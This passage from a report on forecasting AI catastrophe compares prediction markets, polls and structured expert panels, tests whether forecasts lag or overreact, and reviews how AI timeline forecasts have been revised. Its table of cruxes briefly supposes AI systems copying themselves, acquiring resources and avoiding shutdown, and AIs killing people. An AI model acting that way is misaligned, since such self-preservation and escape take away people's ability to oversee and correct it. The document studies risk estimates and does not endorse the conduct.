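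It is also unclear whether the analysts were acting as experts. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl noted that the analysts chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. The review found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that study, which was unpublished, the forecasters did about 3% better.

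The analysts' market had little influence, whatever its accuracy. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials who knew about these forecasting programs. Of these, 60% named bureaucratic politics as a barrier and 56% named a lack of interest in probabilities.

### A real-money market in 2023 and 2024

The tournament's traders used play money, and real money might have made its markets more accurate. Strijbis and colleagues ran a geopolitical market that paid out real money, although the organizers gave each participant only €10 to start with. About 300 people traded in each of three rounds, which together covered 55 events. On roughly 25 events that the prediction polls at Good Judgment Open or Metaculus also covered, the market had a Brier score of 0.046 and the polls 0.073, on the 0 to 1 scale.

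Six of the 24 comparisons in the published table concern Argentina's 2023 presidential race, and they account for about 90% of the market's lead. Before the runoff, the market gave the eventual winner, Javier Milei, a 45% chance, while Good Judgment Open gave him 23%. Without Argentina, the scores are 0.018 and 0.022, close to a tie.

The paper warns that the questions and deadlines didn't always match and that many of the events were very unlikely. The three platforms also had different users, so even a larger gap between them wouldn't show that money caused it.

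### From 82 days to 2050

The median tournament question stayed open for 82 days, and the middle half lasted between 40 and 153 days. Many AI questions have similarly short time frames, such as whether a company will release a model by March or whether a bill will pass this session. The tournament is a good guide for these questions, and its results suggest that who is forecasting matters more than whether they trade or state probabilities.

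A forecast from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 covers a period more than 100 times as long as the median tournament question. The polls' early lead over the auction market may well grow over such a period, since traders have even less reason to tie up money for decades than for months. That is a reason to prefer a poll to a market, but the poll's forecast could still be badly wrong.

The project also used outcomes to identify superforecasters, decide how much weight to give each person, and set the amount of extremizing. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, and borrowing the tournament's settings could be seriously misleading. The extremizing that the project used for ordinary teams would turn the 3% chance of extinction from AI that experts gave in 2022 into about 0.5%. That would remove most of their disagreement with the superforecasters, who said 0.38%, without any evidence that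 the lower number is closer to the truth.

Most tournament questions also had usable base rates. Someone forecasting whether a president will leave office within three months can count how often presidents have done so. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on which class of events it is compared with. For a president's departure, most sensible comparisons give similar answers. But for AI catastrophe, comparing AI with earlier technologies suggests a very low risk, while comparing humans with species that met a more capable competitor suggests a high one.

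Superforecasters earned their title on questions where a good base rate and attention to the news help a lot. Knowledge of the subject might matter more when a question has no agreed base rate. Technicalities and Yagudin suggest that expertise could bring significant gains in fields like machine learning, but they are only 40% confident in that view.

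## Running a structured expert panel

Specialists may know things about AI that superforecasters don't, but an ordinary meeting isn't enough to draw that knowledge out. People settle too early on one line of thought, junior members keep their doubts to themselves, and confident speakers have too much influence. Structured panels try to prevent these problems while still letting people hear each other's reasons.

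### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi dates from the 1950s and takes place entirely in writing:

1. Each panelist answers the questions alone, giving an estimate, a range and reasons.
2. The organizer sends everyone all the answers and comments without names, along with the median.
3. Each panelist reads them and answers again, changing the estimate or keeping it.
4. After a set number of rounds, often two, the organizer takes the median of the final answers.

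Panelists can't tell whether an argument came from a famous professor or a graduate student, but they can see where the majority stands. Green, Armstrong and Graefe warn in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (2007) that knowing the majority view may lead panelists to conform.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets people talk:

1. Each panelist reads the background material and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible one and a best estimate.
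2. A facilitator shows the group these estimates without names and asks for evidence on both sides. Nobody has to agree.
3. Each panelist privately makes a second set of estimates.
4. The organizer averages the second-round best estimates.

A live discussion can clear up misunderstandings that written comments miss, such as two panelists reading "loss of control" differently. It also gives a senior panelist more chance to sway the rest, so the second estimate has to be private.

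The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne used a version of IDEA to predict which social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In a validation test, its groups predicted 84% of the findings correctly. That is a good result, but we can't tell from the figure alone how much the discussion added beyond a plain average.

### Meetings, panels and markets in the laboratory

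*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) compared these four methods directly, using 227 students in 44 groups. Members of a nominal group make private estimates, talk, and then make private estimates again, which is close to IDEA. Each group answered ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1% in 1900.

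| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The overall differences between methods were not statistically significant, but with only 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Delphi was the only method that significantly beat a simple average of the members' first estimates. Most of a panel's benefit may therefore come from averaging, which requires no discussion.

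The students' opinions of the methods didn't match the results very well. They rated nominal groups best and markets worst. Delphi participants saw the most disagreement but had the most confidence in their answers, while people in ordinary meetings had the least confidence, even though they thought their groups had cooperated well.

The students had no bosses among them and all knew roughly the same things. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy, and structured methods to help more where members know different things. Both conditions are likely on an AI panel, so Delphi's advantage could be larger there, but this experiment can't confirm that. A field experiment in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* found that Delphi and markets did equally well on long-term forecasting problems.

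### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the organizer does or soon will. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the model was an important aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

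1. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The true answer should fall below the first of these 5% of the time and above the last 5% of the time.
2. The analyst uses the test questions to give each expert a calibration score and an information score.
3. The analyst multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining products so that they add up to 1. These are the weights.
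4. The panel's answer to each real question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

The three percentiles create four intervals, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If p stands for these shares and s for the shares an expert actually achieved, the mismatch is

$$I(s,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

An interval that contained no answers adds zero to the mismatch. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst multiplies the mismatch by twice the number of test questions and looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 suggests that the expert is poorly calibrated.

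The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It uses the same formula, but compares the probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% with the share of the plausible range that each interval covers.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions about percentages, so the plausible range is 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three percentiles for every question. The true answers are 12, 37, 41, 46, 48, 52, 54, 60, 72 and 88.

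| | Priya | Tom | Wen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles given | 20, 50, 80 | 35, 50, 65 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| Weight (calibration cutoff 0.05) | 43% | 57% | 0% |

Priya's mismatch is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, which corresponds to 0.83 in the table. Her intervals cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the range, so her information score is 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30), or 0.23. Wen's ranges are much narrower, but they contained only four of the ten answers when they should have contained nine.

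Suppose the real question is whether AI failures will cost more than some large sum next year. Priya's distribution implies a probability of 10%, Tom's 4% and Wen's 0.1%. Averaging these with equal weights gives 4.7%, while Cooke's weights give 6.6%.

Ten questions are few enough that one answer can noticeably change the panel's forecast. If the answer to one question had been 64 instead of 72, Tom's calibration score would have risen to 0.83 and his weight to 78%, and the panel's forecast would have fallen to 5.3%.

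### Whether the weights help

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate, their term for good calibration. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested whether weighting the experts corrects for this poor calibration.

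The weighted panel beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison is partly circular because the same test questions were used to set the weights and score the panel. A fairer test sets the weights using 80% of the questions and scores the panel on the rest. The weighted panel then won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if the two methods were equally good.

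The gains shrank on new questions. The weighted panel's calibration score was only about 75% of the equally weighted panel's, but its information score was about twice as high, so the product of the two was still higher. Colson and Cooke regard the loss of calibration as small because individual experts' scores often differ by a factor of thousands. But an organizer worried mainly about overconfidence may not want to trade calibration for narrower ranges. Also, in a study with ten test questions, the remaining 20% is only two questions.

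Robert Clemen, who first raised this problem, left out one test question at a time and predicted it using weights from the others. The weighted panel did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Cooke replied that leaving out single questions is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the panel's combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head likewise gives the missing head only a 32% chance.

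The bias is real, but the example also shows how unstable the weights can be when experts have answered few questions. Weighting can also eliminate most of the panel. In 12 of the 33 studies, the weighted panel and the best single expert had identical scores, which suggests that one person had all the weight. Two of these panels had 20 or more members.

An AI panel could test its experts with questions about benchmark results or incident counts over the next few months. These questions would expose people like Wen, but they are much less certain to identify good judges of catastrophe, so it makes sense to publish the equally weighted result as well.

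### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

A panel can also try to explain a disagreement instead of averaging the forecasts. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

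The institute picked 22 people because they disagreed. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The institute began its search for the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project.

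Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, events that would change their forecasts. Participants also debated on a private forum, and most of the skeptics attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

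The skeptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to policymakers' response after the release of GPT-4, so the arguments had even less effect than the medians suggest.

At the end, both sides could state the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed. Small changes in belief are also common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

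### Which events would change their minds

The organizers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The table shows each group's median estimates of the chance that an event happens by 2030, and of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event does happen and if it doesn't. METR is a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

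| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
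| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median skeptic wouldn't change their own view if alignment researchers became less worried. Faster economic growth, a popular topic in debates about AI, wouldn't change the view of the median member of either group.

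The METR question did the most to bring the groups together, but the effect was small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a skeptic they call Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Blake barely moves and Yael goes up to 30.5%, so the gap grows from 22.7 points to about 30.3. If it doesn't, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2. Averaging their views on how likely the finding is gives 22%, so the expected gap is

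$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

That is only about a point smaller than before. Most of the expected agreement comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if nothing happens, and a dramatic finding would push this pair further apart.

The skeptics could not have expected to change their forecasts by much, because a forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it above 1%.

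The conditional answers are shaky. One question supposed that AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, but 17% when they had about an hour. The lower figure implies that the killings would be evidence of lower risk. I would therefore trust the table to show which topics each side cares about, but not the exact percentages.

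### What the two sides disagreed about underneath

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected robotics to lag, societies to adopt AI slowly, and killing every human to remain very hard.

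The gap narrows for longer periods and a broader range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. For the same outcomes before 2100, they gave 35% and 7.6%.

The two groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. The skeptics argued that humanity would die out only if many separate things went wrong, while the concerned group argued that it would survive only if many things went right. The skeptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. A benchmark result is unlikely to settle this dispute, so a decision-maker shouldn't count on the gap closing by 2030.

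### Choices for the organizer

The choice of panelists probably matters most. The collaboration's 20% and 0.12% came from people selected for holding strong views, so neither figure estimates what AI researchers or superforecasters in general believe. An organizer who wants a representative panel should write down the selection rule before inviting anyone, and publish it along with the number who declined. Panelists recommended by one funder or social circle tend to have heard the same arguments.

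Panelists can know who is on the panel without knowing who gave which estimate. This lets them ask a biologist about biology and makes it easier to disagree with the biologist's estimate. Two rounds are a sensible default. The organizer should set the number of rounds in advance, because continuing until panelists agree encourages them to give in.

The panel's report should include the estimates from the first and last rounds, panelists' reasons for changing them, and the full spread of answers. These details make it easier to spot four common failures.

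When panelists defer to status, their estimates move toward a senior member's view without any new reasons. It helps to ask everyone why they changed their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues did this and learned that policy news had moved some people more than the debate had. Early anchoring happens when the first number people see pulls later estimates toward it. An organizer who wants to mention an earlier panel's 3% estimate can have a random half of the panel answer before seeing it. A large gap between the two halves would reveal anchoring.

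Selective dropout can create an apparent trend even when nobody has changed their mind. If five panelists say 20% and five say 1%, the median is 10.5%. If three of the low group then leave, the median rises to 20%. Organizers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those who stayed, and can avoid it by calculating any change using only people who answered both rounds.

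A single summary number can also hide two camps. At the end of the collaboration, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. The median of all 22 forecasts was therefore 2.2%, while the mean was about 12%. Readers could mistake either number for a consensus, although the median falls in the gap between the camps and the mean is six times the highest skeptic's forecast. Publishing each camp's median and size avoids this, as does a chart with one dot per person.

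## Telling whether a forecast lags or overreacts

A panel's final median reflects its members' views in the week they answered, but a minister may read it a year later. How much this delay matters depends on how well forecasts keep up with news. A lagging forecast moves too little when news arrives, so later revisions tend to continue in the same direction, while an overreacting forecast moves too far and then drifts back.

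*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for lag and overreaction that needs only the forecasts themselves. It doesn't require knowing how far a forecast should have moved, which nobody knows for AI.

### The movement test

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked on average:

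$$\text{average of }\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 \;=\; \text{average fall in } p(1-p)$$

Someone who keeps changing their mind should be learning something, and so should end up more certain. This follows because, for a single step from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A rational forecast is the average of the forecasts that might replace it, so p − p′ averages zero, and so does the product. Too much movement means forecasts tend to drift back toward 50%, and too little means they tend to keep moving away from it.

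Suppose a forecast goes from 30% to 55%, 25%, 50%, 20% and then 0%, because the event didn't happen. Its movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.0625 + 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.345. Uncertainty fell from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to zero, so the forecast moved 64% more than the uncertainty fell.

The rule holds only on average, so a single path like that one can look like overreaction even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Someone forecasting whether two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 0.3125. The two movements average 0.1875, but neither equals it. By a formula in the paper, a single path that starts at 30% would need a movement of about 2.5 to fail the test at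 the usual 5% level, seven times the movement of that earlier path.

The path of a single forecast can never show that it moved too little. Suppose a politician will win unless they make a gaffe before election day. Each quiet day raises their chances slightly, so a correct forecast may climb from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, all upward.

Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement across all the questions is at least 3. That takes about 15 questions that start at 30%, but over 100 that start at 3%. Even then the test can easily miss a fault. In their simulations of a forecaster who gave every piece of evidence 20% too much weight, the test detected this 10% of the time with 10 questions, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100.

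The test also doesn't work on a predicted date, such as the year AI will match human researchers, because dates aren't on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst would first have to ask for the probability that it happens by a given year.

### What the test found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people in the geopolitical tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and 64% of forecasters moved too much. Random errors in entering numbers probably don't explain this, since they would have to be around 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%. Overreaction was also a fairly stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

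Markets came closer to the rational standard. Prices on the British betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much during sports matches, and only 1.2% too much after the researchers removed very small trades.

But an average near zero can hide two opposite errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people to start from even odds and then gave them a clue of known reliability. People moved too far when the clue was less than about 64% reliable and not far enough when it was more reliable. The paper's fitted curve implies that someone who should go from 50% to 55% goes to about 56.5%, while someone who should go from 50% to 90% goes only to about 83%.

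Augenblick and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 stock index. They couldn't measure how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left until settlement instead, since today's news is usually weak evidence about an index level three months away and strong evidence about tomorrow's. Prices moved too much early on and too little near the end. For options, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, but the laboratory result doesn't have that problem.

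Most AI news is weak evidence about what will happen in 2050. If forecasters also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence about AI, their long-run forecasts will move too much after an ordinary model release and too little after the rare finding that should change their minds.

### Small, frequent steps

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 tournament forecasters who worked alone on 481 questions in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020). They sorted the forecasters by how often and how far each person revised their forecasts on half of the questions, then calculated their Brier scores on the other half, using the 0 to 2 scale, where lower is better.

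| | Large steps | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent updates | 0.432 | 0.394 |
| Frequent updates | 0.374 | 0.292 |

The two habits seem to help for different reasons. People who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who updated often were no more accurate than others at first, but their final forecasts were much better, and they also read more news.

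Telling people to revise their forecasts in smaller steps would therefore be a mistake. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every step 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making steps 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%, which suggests slight underreaction. But the same forecasters' predictions also moved too much over time, especially among those who took large steps. This could happen if they shift back and forth on minor news but move too little on important news, as people do in laboratory experiments.

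### How each method goes wrong

**Markets** can overshoot. Momentum traders buy because a price has risen, and a single large order can use up all the offers near the current price, particularly overnight when few people are trading. Clinton and Huang found that daily price changes before the 2024 election were weakly or negatively correlated from one day to the next, so in some contracts a fall tended to follow a rise. It makes sense to wait a day before acting on a sudden jump, unless public news explains it.

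Some apparent overreaction comes from how an exchange displays its prices. If the last trade alternates between a bid of 63 cents and an ask of 68, each switch adds 0.0025 of movement. Without any news, a hundred switches add 0.25, as much as the entire uncertainty of a 50% forecast. The movement test should therefore use the midpoint between bid and ask when applied to a market.

**Pooled surveys** go out of date between waves and before publication. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 18 August to 15 September and came out on 10 November, when the answers were 8 to 12 weeks old.

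A survey can even go out of date before it closes. In Wave 8, which opened on 20 April 2026, experts predicted the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Over 80% of the increase that the median expert had predicted for the rest of the year had come in less than three weeks.

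**Prediction polls** lag because old answers stay in the average. Suppose ten people say 20%, and then news arrives that justifies 60%. If a different two of them correctly revise their forecasts each week, the average rises to 28%, 36%, 44%, 52% and then 60%, taking five weeks to catch up. In the tournament, forecasters working alone averaged only two forecasts per question, although a typical question stayed open for nearly three months. A website can reduce this lag by showing how many people have updated since the news.

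**Structured expert panels** can change their numbers only in scheduled rounds, and their members may feel committed to views they have defended in front of colleagues. The tournament offers indirect evidence that this makes forecasts worse, because about 19% of its forecasts repeated the person's previous number, and people who did this more often were slightly less accurate. An organizer can check whether commitment is affecting a panel by giving the old question to a few new specialists who haven't seen the panel's answers. If they read the same evidence and give forecasts well above or below the panel's, its members may be holding on to earlier views.

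### How AI forecasts have moved

Wave 8 also repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, nine months earlier, about how large an effect AI will have on society by 2040. Panelists gave probabilities for levels on Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
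|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts between the two waves, closing half the gap between the groups. They may have been slow to take AI seriously in 2025, or the news between waves may have surprised them more. Two waves aren't enough to tell which, but if superforecasters keep rising in later waves, lag becomes more likely.

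Some individual answers also changed more than the averages did. Among people who answered both times, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Some of this is probably day-to-day variation in how people answer.

Individual forecasters' dates have swung more. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the following two years. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he was finishing his research into why people's dates for human-level AI kept getting later when everything changed.

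The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has the best-documented revisions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
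|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their model forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive had given that less than a 4% chance. All of these forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

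The November milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, so it doesn't belong in the table. The group also decided in August that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically possible. Some earlier forecasts may not have assumed this, so a small part of the shift since December could come from a change in the question.

### Lag or a run of surprising news

Three revisions in a row toward earlier dates look like lag. If the forecasters had fully accounted for each piece of news, the next revision should have been as hard to predict as the first. But if each revision is equally likely to move the date earlier or later, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time. The forecasters also share evidence and a model, so their revisions count as roughly one series instead of several.

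The longer record doesn't go in one direction either. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that when AI 2027 came out in 2025, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder coding milestone was 2030. His dates then moved about two years later before moving earlier again. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%.

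The best evidence of lag is that the group already had signs of faster progress in August. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the extra speed coders gained from AI was doubling every two months, or every 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. Caution was reasonable, because employees probably overestimate the benefit and a METR study had found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%. Still, the group could have predicted some of November's surprise from what it knew in August, which makes lag a little more likely than bad luck.

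Repeated moves toward *later* dates would be weaker evidence of lag, because a forecaster's median date can move later without any change in their view of AI. Someone who thinks an event has the same chance of happening every year, and a 50% chance of happening within five years, will still say "five years from now" after a year in which nothing happens, which makes their median date a year later.

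A proper test would work like this:

1. Choose many events and ask for the probability of each by a fixed date, once a quarter.
2. For each forecast, pair every revision with the one that came before it.
3. Fit a line that predicts the later revision from the earlier one. A positive slope indicates lag, a negative slope indicates overreaction, and a slope near zero means that the revisions were responses to new surprises.

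If the slope is 0.3, a forecast that has just risen 10 points will rise another 3 on average, and a reader could add those 3 points now. The questions should cover several subjects and years, because AI forecasts tend to move together.

In a quicker version of the test, forecasters give a median prediction for next quarter's result on one measure, such as METR's task length. If they have learned from each result, the next one is equally likely to land above or below their median. Five results in a row showing faster progress than the median prediction would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Until someone has run such a test on AI timelines, using the latest forecast unadjusted is safer than extrapolating the trend in revisions.

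### How old a forecast may be

The movement rule also shows how quickly a forecast goes out of date. Between now and settlement, a rational forecast of p will have an average movement of p(1 − p). If news arrives at a steady rate, a tenth of that movement comes in the first tenth of the time. Someone who can tolerate a typical drift of d should therefore replace a forecast once it reaches

$$\text{maximum age} = \text{time left when people answered} \times \frac{d^2}{p(1-p)}$$

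| Forecast | Tolerable drift | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, with 15 months left | 10 points | 18 days |
| 50%, with 15 months left | 20 points | 10 weeks |
| LEAP experts' 62% for an AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050 | 10 points | 1 year |
| 2022 tournament experts' 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 | 3 points | 2.4 years |

Kokotajlo's August forecast gave even odds of an automated coder within 15 months, which puts it close to the first two rows of the table. Quarterly updates are too slow for anyone who needs that probability to within 10 percentage points. The 2022 extinction estimate passed its limit around the start of 2025.

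These limits are rough because news doesn't arrive steadily. In the betting and options data, most of the uncertainty disappeared near the end, so a forecast usually goes out of date more slowly than the formula implies at first and faster later. For a very unlikely event, the formula averages many years of almost no change with a rare large jump.

A major surprise should override the limit. Anyone commissioning a forecast can decide in advance what counts as one, such as a result outside the forecasters' stated range or one that achieves most of the progress they predicted for a year. METR's May result would have met the second condition before Wave 8 closed.

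A forecast's age should be counted from the day people answered, not the day it was published. By that measure, some of LEAP's Wave 2 answers would already have been too old for a 10-week limit when they were published.

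## How each group has done on AI questions

A recent forecast isn't worth much if the people who made it have usually been wrong about AI. By late 2026, enough AI questions had settled to start comparing the groups' records. Superforecasters, who had the best record in geopolitics, underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did. This is evidence that the experts are better at forecasting AI progress, but much weaker evidence that they are right to worry more about catastrophe.

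### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals are probably swapped.

Participants forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organizers gave prizes for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. On questions about years after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast, because a prize awarded as late as 2100 would not motivate them.

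The table shows each group's median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe means more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

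The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters' for 2100, and 35 times for 2030. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts in all fields and 1% among superforecasters. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks.

Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, as people tend to do when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

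The tournament's AI experts were not a cross-section of AI researchers and may have known more about AI risk than about building AI. According to comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who saw only a small part of the tournament but "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning."

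### The first 38 outcomes

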